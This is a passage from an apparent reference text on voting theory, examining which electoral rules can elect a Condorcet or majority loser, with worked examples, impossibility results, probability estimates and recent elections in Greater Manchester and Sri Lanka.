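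Instant-runoff voting, also called the alternative vote, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes their ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, until someone has a majority. In the seven-voter plurality example, L has three first places and A and B have two each, so the rule must break a tie for last place. L loses either way, because whichever of A and B remains inherits the other's two ballots and wins 4–3. The tie-break determines whether the winner is B or A, the Condorcet winner.

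Coombs' method works like instant-runoff voting but removes the candidate with the most last places. In *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, Grofman and Feld (2004) give a short proof that under both methods the winner has a majority at some stage, and so would beat each candidate still in the race at that point. If no candidate has a majority of first places, Coombs' method removes a majority loser first. A mild Condorcet loser can last longer. In the five-voter profile from the start of this reference, A wins at once with three first places. If the count continued, A and B would tie for the most last places, and L would lose the final 2–3 to whichever of them survived.

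Felsenthal describes sequential pairwise voting as common in parliaments choosing between versions of a bill. Two options face each other, the winner faces the next option on the agenda, and so on. A Condorcet loser drops out in the first vote it enters.

STAR voting adds a runoff between the top two candidates to score voting. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and each ballot counts in the runoff as one vote for the finalist the voter scored higher. In the earlier seven-voter example where L won on points, a runoff between L and A on the same ballots would elect A 4–3.

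### One victory is a low bar

A final duel guarantees only that the winner can beat one rival. Take three voters and four candidates:

- 1 voter: D > A > B > C
- 1 voter: A > B > C > D
- 1 voter: C > D > A > B

Suppose the agenda for sequential pairwise voting starts with A against D, then brings in C and finally B. D beats A 2–1, C beats D 2–1, and B beats C 2–1. B wins, although all three voters prefer A to B. B is not a Condorcet loser, because it beats C, and since B entered last, it needed only that victory to win the election.

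Elimination can also remove the strongest candidate before the final. Grofman and Feld spread voters evenly along a line from 0 to 100, with candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91, and assume that voters prefer nearer candidates. The candidate at 50 has the most first places, 21%, and would beat every rival head-to-head. But instant-runoff voting first eliminates the two outer candidates, and their votes transfer to the candidates at 29 and 71, who then have 39.5% each. The central candidate now has the fewest votes and is eliminated. Coombs' method elects the central candidate here. Grofman and Feld prove that it always elects the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from the voter's favourite position.

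There is a further drawback, which Felsenthal puts in the same class of disqualifying faults as electing a majority loser. Extra support can make a winner lose. Felsenthal's example has 17 voters:

- 3 voters: A > B > C
- 2 voters: A > C > B
- 4 voters: B > A > C
- 2 voters: B > C > A
- 4 voters: C > A > B
- 2 voters: C > B > A

A is eliminated with five first places, and B beats C 9–8 in the final. But if the last two voters move B up to first place, C is eliminated instead of A, and A beats B 9–8 in the final. Supporters of runoffs have to weigh the benefit of keeping out Condorcet losers against the risk that a candidate loses by gaining support.

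### Winning outright with less than half the vote

Some two-round systems skip the runoff even when the leader is short of a majority. Felsenthal gives the usual first-round threshold as at least 40%, yet lists the system as one that never elects a Condorcet loser or a majority loser. That is true only if the threshold is at least half. Take 100 voters:

- 41 voters: L > A > B
- 30 voters: A > B > L
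- 29 voters: B > A > L

With a threshold of 40%, L wins in the first round, although 59 voters rank L last. A runoff would have elected A 59–41.

Article 138 of Costa Rica's constitution sets a threshold of this kind: the leading presidential candidate wins with more than 40% of the valid votes. Articles 97 and 98 of Argentina's constitution require more than 45%, or at least 40% and a lead of more than ten percentage points. L would win outright in both countries with 41% against 30% and 29%. If the opposition divided 31–28 instead, L's lead would be exactly ten points, so Argentina would hold a runoff, while Costa Rica would still elect L. The required lead therefore helps the opposition only when its votes are divided somewhat unevenly, which is when vote splitting hurts it least.

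A 40% threshold is still much safer than plurality. Under Costa Rica's rule, a candidate whom 60% of voters rank last cannot win, however many candidates stand, because that candidate cannot get more than 40% of the first-round vote and would lose any runoff.

### Ballots with room for too few names

The supplementary vote is a contingent vote in which voters mark only a first and a second choice. If nobody has a majority of first choices, all but the top two candidates are eliminated. A ballot for an eliminated candidate then counts towards a finalist if it names one as second choice. Otherwise it is exhausted and has no effect on the final.

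Seventeen voters are enough to show the danger:

- 6 voters: L first
- 5 voters: A > B > C > L
- 4 voters: B > C > A > L
- 2 voters: C > B > A > L

L and A advance to the final round with six and five votes. B's four supporters named C as their second choice, and C's two supporters named B, so all six ballots are exhausted. L beats A 6–5, although 11 of the 17 voters rank L last.

With full rankings, L would lose. Instant-runoff voting would elect B, who would overtake A after receiving C's two ballots and then beat L 11–6 after receiving A's five. The contingent vote would produce the same final as the supplementary vote, L against A, but A would win it 11–6.

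On the recorded ballots, however, L is not a Condorcet loser. L beats A, since six ballots rank L above A, five rank A above L, and the other six rank neither. L also ties 6–6 with C and loses only to B, 6–11. The ballots left out of a final like this are exactly those that rank neither finalist, so the final count matches the head-to-head result on the recorded ballots, and the final-duel proof still holds for them. L is a Condorcet loser only when compared with its rivals on the voters' full preferences.

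The majority loser criterion needs restating for such ballots, because a candidate whom voters leave out has no recorded last place. Under the restated criterion, a candidate whom more than half the voters leave out must lose, unless no candidate is listed by more than half. Without that exception, an election in which every voter named a different favourite could have no winner. On complete ballots, the restatement agrees with the original criterion if an explicit last place counts as not being listed. In the 17-voter election, 11 voters leave out L and the same 11 list B, so the restated criterion rules L out, and the supplementary vote fails it by electing L.

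When ballots allow only two choices, a Condorcet loser cannot win a three-candidate race, because two choices amount to a full ranking. With four or more candidates, the worst case is as bad as under plurality. Suppose L has 26 first choices, A, B and C have 25 each, and all the supporters of A, B and C rank L last. A tie-break sends A to the final against L. If B's and C's supporters name each other's candidate second, their ballots don't count in the final, and L beats A 26–25 even though 75 of the 101 voters rank L last.

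### Limited ballots in England and Sri Lanka

England has returned to the supplementary vote. According to a ministerial statement, *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026* (Dixon, 2026), voters chose elected mayors this way under an Act of 2000 until legislation in 2022 replaced the system with plurality. The 2026 Act, which became law on 29 April, restores the supplementary vote for mayors and for police and crime commissioners. So far the change applies only to the mayors of combined authorities and combined county authorities, which join several councils together. The government said in a parliamentary answer on 4 November that it would extend the system to police commissioners and other mayors "in due course" (UK Parliament, *Mayors*, 2026).

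Greater Manchester used the restored system to elect a mayor in July 2026. According to Salford Now's *Labour's Bev Craig elected Mayor of Greater Manchester* (2026), Craig won 47.15% of first choices and Reform UK's candidate 20.99%. Second choices added 58,076 votes for Craig and 45,250 for the opponent, and Craig won the final by 309,525 to 157,178. The election site Who Can I Vote For? lists 538,659 ballot papers, of which 5,328 were spoilt, so 66,628 valid ballots counted for neither finalist. These were about 12% of all valid ballots and 39% of those cast for the five eliminated candidates. They could not have changed the result, because Craig's final total was 58% of all valid ballots, which means that a majority of voters had placed Craig above the other finalist.

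Sri Lanka elects its president in a similar way but lets voters mark three choices. If nobody wins more than half the valid votes, ballots for eliminated candidates go to whichever finalist they rank higher. Ballots that name neither finalist are exhausted. The three-choice limit can cause this only when there are five or more candidates, because three choices are enough to rank four.

In practice, few later choices count. Sri Lanka's presidential election went to a second count for the first time in 2024. The Election Commission of Sri Lanka's *Presidential Election* (2024) shows that Anura Kumara Dissanayake rose from 5,634,915 votes to 5,740,179 and Sajith Premadasa from 4,363,035 to 4,530,902. The first-count percentages in Ada Derana's *Anura, Sajith and Ranil’s first count totals released as second count begins* (2024) imply about 13.32 million valid votes. About 3.05 million ballots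 were therefore exhausted, more than nine in ten of those cast for eliminated candidates. Dissanayake won 56% of the votes in the final count but only 43% of all valid votes. If everyone who cast a valid vote had chosen between the two, Premadasa would have won only if about 70% of those with exhausted ballots preferred him, and the ballots don't show whether they did.

The executive presidency may not last. Dissanayake's party promised to abolish it, but Fonseka (2026) reported on 12 November in *Promises Made, Promises Unmet* that the promised constitutional reforms had yet to begin.

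### When voters stop ranking, give equal scores or stay home

Ballots can also run out because voters choose to rank only a few candidates. Instant-runoff voting with no limit on rankings can then elect a majority's last choice:

- 4 voters: L only
- 3 voters: A > B
- 2 voters: B only

B drops out, two ballots are exhausted, and L beats A 4–3. If B's two supporters consider L the worst candidate, then five of the nine voters do, and A would have won 5–4 if all nine ballots had counted in the final. The result also violates the restated majority loser criterion, because five voters leave out L and five list B. Bucklin voting meets that criterion, by the same argument as for complete ballots. It would elect B here, because second-place votes give B a majority and L cannot reach one.

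Responsibility for the result is different here than under the supplementary vote, because B's supporters could have protected themselves by adding A, while the voters in the 17-voter election had no room for a third name. But a voter who stops early may be indifferent between the remaining candidates, in which case the exhausted ballot represents that voter accurately.

STAR ballots can lose a comparison even when voters score every candidate. With six possible scores and seven candidates, every voter must give at least two candidates the same score. In the following election, L's five supporters give all the others 0. The other six voters rank L last and give their other candidates 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order:

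| Voters | A | B | C | D | E | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **2** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 25 |

L and A reach the runoff. Four voters score A higher, five score L higher, and the last two give both finalists 0, although they prefer A. L wins 5–4, even though it is a majority loser and would lose to every rival 5–6 on full preferences. The last two voters had to give some candidates the same score, but they could have elected A by giving it 1 point and tying candidates they ranked higher instead. To do so, they would have needed to guess that A might face L in the runoff. With six candidates or fewer, voters can give every candidate a different score, but they are not required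 to.

A separate second round avoids exhausted ballots, since everyone can choose between the finalists after learning who they are, but voters must turn out again. In the earlier election with 41 votes for L, 30 for A and 29 for B, the runoff would be between L and A. If all of L's and A's supporters return but only ten of B's do, L wins 41–40. L is still the last choice of 59 of the original 100 voters, but of only 40 of the 81 who voted in the runoff.

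Theorists usually set this possibility aside. Grofman and Feld, for instance, assume that neither the electorate nor its preferences change between rounds when they treat instant-runoff voting as equivalent to a series of separate ballots. On that assumption, the two-round system with a majority threshold meets both loser criteria, and L's 41–40 victory is not a counterexample because it results from who voted. New voters may also join in the second round, and campaigning between rounds may change minds, so a first-round Condorcet loser can win the runoff because a majority now prefers it.

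## Pairwise methods that exclude the loser, and what this costs

Several Condorcet-consistent methods exclude a Condorcet loser without a final duel. The six below use the same head-to-head results as minimax, but unlike minimax, they take into account, directly or through Borda scores, that L has no victories.

### Six methods and why they are safe

Copeland's method, from 1951, gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie. L has no points, and every rival has at least one point, because it beats L.

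Kemeny's method, from 1959, scores complete rankings of the candidates. A ranking earns one point each time a voter agrees with it about a pair of candidates, and the top candidate in the ranking with the most points wins. If a ranking has the Condorcet loser, L, at the top, moving L to the bottom changes only the pairs that include L. More voters agree with the new order than with the old one in each of those pairs, so a ranking with L at the top never has the most points.

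Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, takes the head-to-head victories from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the candidate with no accepted defeat. Every candidate in a cycle must beat another candidate in it, and L beats no one, so a victory over L can never complete a cycle. The method therefore accepts every victory over L, and L cannot win.

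Markus Schulze's method, proposed in 1997, uses chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C that is as strong as the weaker of the two victories. One candidate defeats another if its strongest chain to that candidate is stronger than the strongest chain back. A candidate whom nobody defeats in this sense wins. No chain starts from L, but every rival has a chain to L, so every rival defeats L. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) describes it as a slight modification of minimax and counts more than 200 organizations that use it as of October 2026.

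Nanson's method, from 1883, is a repeated Borda count. Each round removes every candidate whose score is at or below the average, and the next round recounts the ballots for those who remain. If all remaining candidates have equal scores, they tie. A Condorcet loser always scores below the average, so the first round removes L.

Black's method, from 1958, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. L cannot be either.

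### The same ballots, different winners

In the nine-voter profile in which minimax elects L, L loses to each rival 4–5 and the rivals beat one another 6–3 in a cycle. Copeland's method gives each rival two points and L none. Under Kemeny's method, A > B > C > L earns 30 points, and moving L to the top would reduce this to 27. Nanson's method eliminates L in the first round because its Borda score of 12 is below the average of 13.5. Because the three margins in the cycle are equal, A, B and C tie under all six methods.

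The methods differ when the cycle is uneven, as in the 11-voter example that Felsenthal uses against minimax:

- 2 voters: L > A > C > B
- 3 voters: L > B > A > C
- 3 voters: C > B > A > L
- 1 voter: B > A > C > L
- 2 voters: A > C > B > L

L loses 5–6 to every rival, and six voters rank L last. Among the rivals, A beats C 8–3, C beats B 7–4 and B beats A 7–4.

| Method | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
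| Minimax | L | L has 5 votes in its worst contest, A and B have 4, and C has 3 |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | Each has two wins |
| Kemeny | A and B tie | A > C > B > L and B > A > C > L earn 37 points each |
| Ranked pairs | A and B tie | The result depends on which 7–4 victory comes first |
| Schulze | A and B tie | Their chains to each other are equally strong, and A defeats C |
| Nanson | B | C and L go out with 16 and 15 points, and B beats A 7–4 |
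| Black | A | A has 18 Borda points, B 17, C 16 and L 15 |

If all 11 voters reversed their ballots, L would beat every rival 6–5 and be the Condorcet winner. Minimax would still elect L, as if L were both the best and the worst candidate. Schulze reports that Donald Saari rejected minimax for this kind of result. Any Condorcet-consistent rule that elects a Condorcet loser outright has the same defect, because reversing the ballots always turns a Condorcet loser into a Condorcet winner.

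### The Smith set

The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that candidate. In both profiles above, the set consists of A, B and C.

A rule that always chooses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it, cannot elect a Condorcet loser L. L's rivals form a group that beats all outsiders, since each of them beats L. If two groups both beat all outsiders, one must contain the other. Otherwise, a candidate found only in the first would both beat and lose to a candidate found only in the second. The Smith set therefore lies within the group of L's rivals and excludes L.

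Five of the six methods always choose from the Smith set, for reasons much like those that exclude L:

- Under Copeland's method, members beat every outsider, while outsiders can earn points only against one another.
- Under ranked pairs and Schulze's method, no chain of victories leads from an outsider to a member.
- Under Kemeny's method, if a ranking has an outsider directly above a member, swapping the two earns more points.
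- Under Nanson's method, the members' average Borda score is above the overall average, so at least one member survives each round.

Black's method is the exception. Felsenthal reproduces an example that Peter Fishburn published in 1977, with five voters and eight candidates:

- 1 voter: A > B > C > F > G > L > D > E
- 1 voter: E > A > B > F > G > L > C > D
- 1 voter: D > E > A > F > G > L > B > C
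- 1 voter: C > D > E > F > G > L > A > B
- 1 voter: B > C > D > F > G > L > E > A

Candidates A to E each beat F, G and L by 3–2. They also form a cycle among themselves, so there is no Condorcet winner and Black's method uses the Borda count. F is fourth on every ballot and has 20 points, while A to E have 19 each, G has 15 and L has 10. Black's method therefore elects F, although F is one of three candidates who each lose to all of the other five.

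F owes this result to G and L, two candidates with no chance of winning. All five voters rank F above both, which gives F half its points. If G and L withdrew, F would lose to every remaining candidate and become the Condorcet loser, with 10 points to 13 each for A to E. The Condorcet loser criterion would then rule out F, but it does not when G and L are running. Minimax also elects F from the full field, because F gets two votes in its worst contest and each of A to E gets one.

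A supporter of Black's method could call F a reasonable compromise, since no voter ranks F below fourth and each of A to E is in the bottom two places on two of the five ballots. Kondratev and Nesterov group Black's method with the Borda count as rules that protect minorities, because both give majorities relatively little power to impose a candidate but give groups a lot of power to block one.

If there are no pairwise ties, this failure needs at least five candidates. Without a Condorcet winner, the Smith set has at least three members. With four candidates, at most one is outside it, and that candidate is the Condorcet loser, whom the Borda count never elects.

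A candidate in the Smith set can still be a poor choice. In the earlier three-voter example of sequential pairwise voting, the Smith set contains all four candidates, including B, although all three voters prefer A to B. A method that declares the whole set tied and breaks the tie by lottery could elect B.

### Practical drawbacks

Copeland's method often fails to produce a single winner. With four candidates and no pairwise ties, it produces one only if there is a Condorcet winner. The six pairwise contests produce six victories. If no candidate had three victories and only one had two, the total would be at most five. Without a Condorcet winner, therefore, at least two candidates must have two victories each and tie for first place.

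Kemeny's method is usually more decisive, but it may require comparing every possible ranking, and ten candidates can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. Under Nanson's method, moving the winner up on some ballots can make that candidate lose. Felsenthal rejects the method for this reason.

All Condorcet-consistent rules also suffer from the no-show paradox, in which voters get a better result by staying home than by voting sincerely. *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions Using Ehrhart Theory* notes that critics often cite this against such rules. But minimax, which can elect a Condorcet loser, suffers from it too, so the paradox does not result from excluding Condorcet losers.

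### Support that makes a winner lose

Excluding them does create a conflict with a narrower condition, positive involvement. This requires that if a candidate wins, adding a voter who ranks that candidate first cannot make the candidate lose. Black's method violates it with eight voters:

- 4 voters: B > A > C
- 3 voters: A > C > B
- 1 voter: C > B > A

B beats A 5–3 but ties with C 4–4, so there is no Condorcet winner. Black's method therefore elects the Borda winner, A, who has 10 points to B's 9 and C's 5. If another voter joins with the ranking A > B > C, B beats both A and C 5–4 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Black's method then elects B, so the new voter's ballot has made their favourite lose.

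If A wins under minimax, adding a voter who ranks A first cannot make A lose. The new voter gives A one more vote in every pairwise contest, so A's score rises by exactly one, and no other candidate's score can rise by more than that.

Holliday proved in 2026 that no rule for all profiles can meet these four conditions together:

1. The Condorcet winner criterion: the rule elects the Condorcet winner, and nobody else, whenever there is one.
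2. The Condorcet loser criterion: the rule never elects a Condorcet loser, even in a tie.
3. Positive involvement.
4. Resolvability: if several candidates tie for victory, then for each of them there is a ballot that one additional voter could cast to make that candidate the sole winner.

A voting method can satisfy any three of the four conditions. The Borda count fails only the first. Minimax fails only the second, the Condorcet loser criterion, as long as the additional voter may rank candidates as tied. A refinement of minimax called leximax, which also compares candidates' other results, satisfies the same three conditions even when every ballot must be a full ranking. Ranked pairs fails only the third condition. Split Cycle, which sets aside the weakest victories in every cycle and elects every candidate left undefeated, fails only the fourth.

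The theorem also implies that Kemeny's method fails positive involvement, because it meets both Condorcet criteria and resolvability. It meets resolvability because, if several rankings tie for the most points, one more ballot that repeats any of them puts that ranking ahead. Copeland's method fails resolvability. For example, if L withdrew from the nine-voter election, A, B and C would still beat one another 6–3 in a cycle, and no single extra voter could reverse any of those results or break the three-way tie.

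### Why the four conditions conflict

The proof uses Holliday's notion of a "defensible" candidate. A candidate is defensible if, whenever some rival beats it, another candidate beats that rival by at least as large a margin. With complete ballots, a rule that meets the Condorcet winner criterion and positive involvement can elect only defensible candidates. Suppose such a rule elects X, although Y beats X by more than anyone beats Y. Add just enough voters who rank X first and Y second for Y to beat every candidate other than X. Y still beats X, so Y is now the Condorcet winner. Positive involvement requires that X still win, but the Condorcet winner criterion requires that only Y win.

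Holliday then starts from an election with 219 voters, shown here with the letters changed:

- 69 voters: L > A > C > D > B
- 64 voters: D > B > A > C > L
- 46 voters: B > C > A > D > L
- 20 voters: C > L > D > B > A
- 18 voters: L > B > A > C > D
- 2 voters: D > L > C > B > A

L loses to A and B 109–110, to D 107–112 and to C 89–130, so L is the Condorcet loser. A series of changes to the electorate leads to a contradiction:

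1. Only A and L are defensible. The rule may not elect L, so A wins alone.
2. Add 26 voters with A > L > B > D > C. A still wins by positive involvement. If A ties, resolvability allows one more voter to make A the sole winner.
3. Remove seven of the L > A > C > D > B voters. L cannot win now, because bringing back seven voters who rank L first would then have kept L among the winners in step 2. The only other defensible candidate is B, so B wins.
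4. Add 23 voters with B > L > D > A > C. B still wins, and again one more voter can break any tie.
5. Remove seven of the L > B > A > C > D voters. L cannot win, for the same reason as in step 3. But L is now the only defensible candidate, so the rule has nobody to elect.

The proof uses the Condorcet loser criterion only in step 1, where L is also a majority loser because 110 of the 219 voters rank L last. The same argument therefore shows that even the weaker majority loser criterion is incompatible with the other three conditions. Minimax avoids the contradiction by electing L at the start, since L's worst defeat, by 41 votes, is smaller than any other candidate's worst defeat.

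The result answers a question that Holliday (2024) left open in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*. The 2024 theorem needed only four candidates, but it also assumed that the winner depends only on the order of the margins by size, so a more complicated rule might still have met all four conditions. The 2026 theorem shows that no rule meets all four in elections of every size. Whether a rule can meet them in elections limited to four candidates remains open. With three candidates, minimax meets all four.

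Weakening the conditions in some obvious ways does not help. The conflict remains even if breaking a tie may take up to 100 new voters, or any other fixed number. It also remains if positive involvement is replaced by negative involvement, which requires that adding a voter who ranks a losing candidate last cannot make that candidate win. Using a lottery does not avoid the problem either. Under any rule that meets both Condorcet criteria, adding a voter who ranks a candidate first will sometimes reduce that candidate's chance of winning from certainty to something less, or from some chance to none.

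Resolvability may be the least harmful property to give up. In the 2024 paper, Holliday counts 1,920 possible patterns of results with four candidates and no two margins equal. Split Cycle leaves a tie in 104 of them, compared with 960 for Copeland's method and none for minimax. These patterns are not equally likely in real elections, but the counts show that a rule can meet both Condorcet criteria and positive involvement while tying far less often than Copeland's method.

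### How theorists weigh the failures

Felsenthal disqualifies a rule if it can, however rarely, do any of four things: elect a majority loser, reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first, elect a candidate when all voters prefer a particular rival, or make a winner lose because of extra support. For other paradoxes, Felsenthal considers how likely they are and is more lenient if they arise only in cycles. Felsenthal still disqualifies minimax and Young's rule, even though they elect majority losers only when there is no Condorcet winner.

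Because of Fishburn's example, Felsenthal judges Black's method not much better than minimax and Young's rule. That leaves Copeland's and Kemeny's methods. Felsenthal prefers Kemeny's because most elections have few candidates and Kemeny's produces fewer ties than Copeland's. The survey does not cover ranked pairs or Schulze's method, though Schulze's has none of the four disqualifying faults and so would have passed the same test.

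No-show paradoxes are not among the four faults, so by Felsenthal's standard a rule's failure of positive involvement is tolerable if it allows the rule to exclude majority losers. But Holliday quotes the economist Joaquín Pérez, who regards positive and negative involvement as perhaps the minimum to require of a rule when new voters arrive.

At a 2010 workshop of voting specialists, 22 participants voted on the best rule for electing a town's mayor, and each could approve as many of 18 rules as they liked (Laslier 2011, *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*). Approval voting won with 15 votes, although it can elect a majority loser. Copeland's method received nine votes, Kemeny's eight, minimax five, Black's three, Nanson's two and plurality none. The totals are only a rough guide to expert opinion, because the organizers improvised the vote and some participants had a city council in mind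 rather than a large electorate.

The participants treated the loser criterion differently in explaining their views. Vincent Merlin wrote that a Condorcet loser should never win but still voted for approval voting, judging the risk to be limited. Felsenthal ranked minimax above the Borda count, even though only the Borda count of the two excludes Condorcet losers, because he gave priority to electing the Condorcet winner. Tideman, who devised ranked pairs, guessed that minimax was the best rule overall after considering voters' trust, the general benefit of the outcome and resistance to tactical voting.

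William Gehrlein argued that the only practical way to choose between voting rules is to ask how likely each is to behave badly, because theorists can always invent an election in which a given rule does. Nurmi (2020), in *The Incidence of Some Voting Paradoxes*, adds that possible failures can be a poor guide to choosing a rule if the preference profiles that occur in practice nearly always have a structure that prevents those failures. For example, when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, there is always a Condorcet winner, and all Condorcet-consistent rules elect that candidate.

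Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016) apply this standard to minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes via Ehrhart Theory*. Fishburn had called these rules "dubious" because they can elect a candidate from a group whose members lose to everyone outside it. Brandt and colleagues accept the objection in theory but conclude that the election of Condorcet losers by these rules is "of no practical relevance".

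Estimates of how often paradoxes occur can also favour rules that exclude the loser. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2014) simulated elections modelled on real ones and found that Black's and Nanson's methods encountered most paradoxes less often than other rules. With three candidates, however, Black's method cannot fail as it does in Fishburn's example, and minimax cannot elect a Condorcet loser.

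If minimax's failures are excusable because they are rare, failures of positive involvement should also be judged by how often they occur. Schulze cites simulations in which his method and minimax agreed in almost 99% of cases. In those cases, using Schulze's method instead of minimax didn't change the result, so it didn't keep out a Condorcet loser.

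## How often the failures are expected

To calculate how often a rule elects a Condorcet loser, theorists must assume how likely each profile is. Most studies use one of two models, and the results depend on which one they use.

### Two models of random electorates

The first model, called impartial culture, draws each voter's ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences* (Diss and Gori, 2020) traces it to Guilbaud in 1952. The second, called impartial anonymous culture, dates from the 1970s. It makes every division of the electorate among the rankings equally likely, regardless of which voter holds which ranking. Because the two names are so alike, "independent model" and "equal-division model" are clearer labels.

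With two voters and three candidates, the voters have the same ranking with probability 1/6 under the independent model. Under the equal-division model, there are 21 equally likely ways to divide the voters among the rankings, and the voters agree in six of them, so the probability is 2/7. The equal-division model therefore makes voters somewhat alike. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each ranking, where each voter draws a ball and returns it with another of the same kind.

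An election with three candidates and seven voters shows how the calculations work. Seven is the smallest number of voters with which plurality can elect a Condorcet loser without a tie. For this to happen, the loser must have three first places and each rival two, and the other four voters must all rank the loser last.

- Under the independent model there are 6⁷ = 279,936 equally likely lists of ballots. Any of the three candidates can be the loser, the first places can fall in 210 ways, and the loser's three supporters can order the rivals in eight ways. That makes 3 × 210 × 8 = 5,040 lists, or 1.8%.
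- Under the equal-division model there are 792 divisions. It matters only how many of the loser's three supporters prefer one rival to the other, which leaves four possibilities for each loser. That makes 12 divisions, or 1.5%.

Neither model resembles a real electorate. Both treat the candidates alike, so no candidate starts out stronger than another and no two tend to appeal to the same voters. Large elections in the independent model are also nearly tied. With a million voters, the typical margin in a head-to-head contest is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%. By contrast, in the equal-division model with three candidates, the winner of a head-to-head contest gets about 66% of the vote on average, however large the electorate.

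Theorists use these models mainly because they allow exact answers. Brandt, Geist and Strobel call both unrealistic but note that they usually produce more paradoxes than other models, so the frequencies they give can serve as worst-case estimates. There are exceptions, such as elections with a polarising candidate, where the failure can be much more common than these models predict.

### Plurality with three candidates

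In a large electorate, plurality elects a Condorcet loser with probability 1/36, or 2.8%, under the equal-division model. Wilson and Pritchard (2007), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, obtain such figures by computer, treating each division of the electorate as a point in space and measuring the volume of the region where the failure occurs. For plurality, the calculation can also be done by hand:

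1. Let p, a and b be the shares of voters who rank L, A and B first. Each share combines two rankings, and the model gives the three shares the probability density 120pab.
2. L wins if p is greater than both a and b. To lose its contests, L must also have less than half the first places, so p lies between 1/3 and 1/2.
3. L loses to A if the voters who rank B first and L second make up less than 1/2 − p of the electorate. Every split of B's supporters between their two possible second choices is equally likely, so the chance is (1/2 − p)/b. In the same way, L loses to B with probability (1/2 − p)/a.
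4. Multiplying these together cancels a and b and leaves 120p(1/2 − p)². For a given p, a can lie anywhere from 1 − 2p to p, a range of length 3p − 1.
5. The integral of 120p(1/2 − p)²(3p − 1) from p = 1/3 to p = 1/2 is 1/108. Any of the three candidates can be the loser, which gives 3/108 = 1/36.

A Condorcet loser exists with probability 15/16 under this model. Plurality elects one with probability 1/36 overall, and with probability 1/36 ÷ 15/16 = 4/135, or about 3.0%, when one exists. Anti-plurality does slightly worse, at 17/576 overall and 17/540, or about 3.1%, when one exists.

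Under the independent model, the two rules fail equally often. Kamwa (2019), in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect*, gives each a failure rate of 3.4% of all elections, or 3.7% of those with a Condorcet loser. The rates are lower in smaller electorates. Kamwa cites calculations by Colman and Pountney in which plurality's rate rises from 1.8% with seven voters, the number in the count above, to 2.9% with 301.

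Under the equal-division model, the strict Borda paradox, in which plurality exactly reverses the majority order, has probability 1/90 among elections without a cycle and 1/96 among all elections. About three in eight of plurality's failures are complete reversals of this kind.

Plurality far more often elects a candidate who would lose head-to-head to at least one rival. Kamwa puts the chance at 34% under the independent model and 20% under the equal-division model. The Borda count reduces these figures only to 18% and 15%. Some of these cases are unavoidable, because in a cycle every possible winner loses to someone.

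### Majority losers

*A Note on the Likelihood of the Absolute Majority Paradoxes* (Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi 2018) studies majority losers separately under the equal-division model. For plurality, the probability of electing one follows from a small change to the calculation above. Consider A's supporters who rank L second and B's supporters who rank L second. L is a Condorcet loser if each group makes up less than 1/2 − p of the electorate, but a majority loser only if the two groups together make up less than 1/2 − p. On a graph with the sizes of the two groups on its axes, the first condition describes a square and the second describes the half of it below a diagonal. Exactly half of plurality's failures therefore elect a majority loser, which happens in 1/72 of all elections, or 1.4%. A majority loser exists in 9/16 of elections under this model, so when there is one, plurality elects it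 with probability 2/81, or 2.5%.

Under the independent model, by contrast, a majority loser almost never exists in a large electorate, because each candidate is last on about a third of the ballots. Nearly all the Condorcet losers that plurality elects under this model are ranked second by many voters. The model is therefore not useful for estimating how often large elections produce majority losers.

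### Other scoring rules

The rate of failure falls quickly as a rule approaches the Borda count. Doi and Nakamura reproduce a table by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes (2000) for 101 voters and three candidates, but don't name the model behind it. Comparing its figures with the large-electorate results for both models suggests which one it uses. Each figure below is the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one, and s is the value of second place.

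| s | 101 voters | Independent model, large electorate | Equal-division model, large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
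| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 1 (anti-plurality) | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.031 |

The 101-voter figures almost certainly assume independent voters. They match that model to within 0.001 except under plurality and anti-plurality, while the equal-division model is clearly too low at s = 0.1. The figures for plurality and anti-plurality are higher than the independent-voter model predicts, probably because of ties. Both rules produce whole-number scores, so two candidates often tie when 101 people vote independently, and a tied win for the loser would count as a failure.

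Going from plurality to s = 0.3 removes about seven eighths of the failures under either model, so a rule close to Borda may be good enough for someone who cares more about other properties. Wilson and Pritchard consider the scoring rule that elects Condorcet winners most often under the equal-division model, where s is about 0.372. When there is a Condorcet winner, this rule elects that candidate 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the Borda count. But it also elects a Condorcet loser in 0.13% of all elections, or about one in 760.

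### Four candidates and Condorcet-consistent rules

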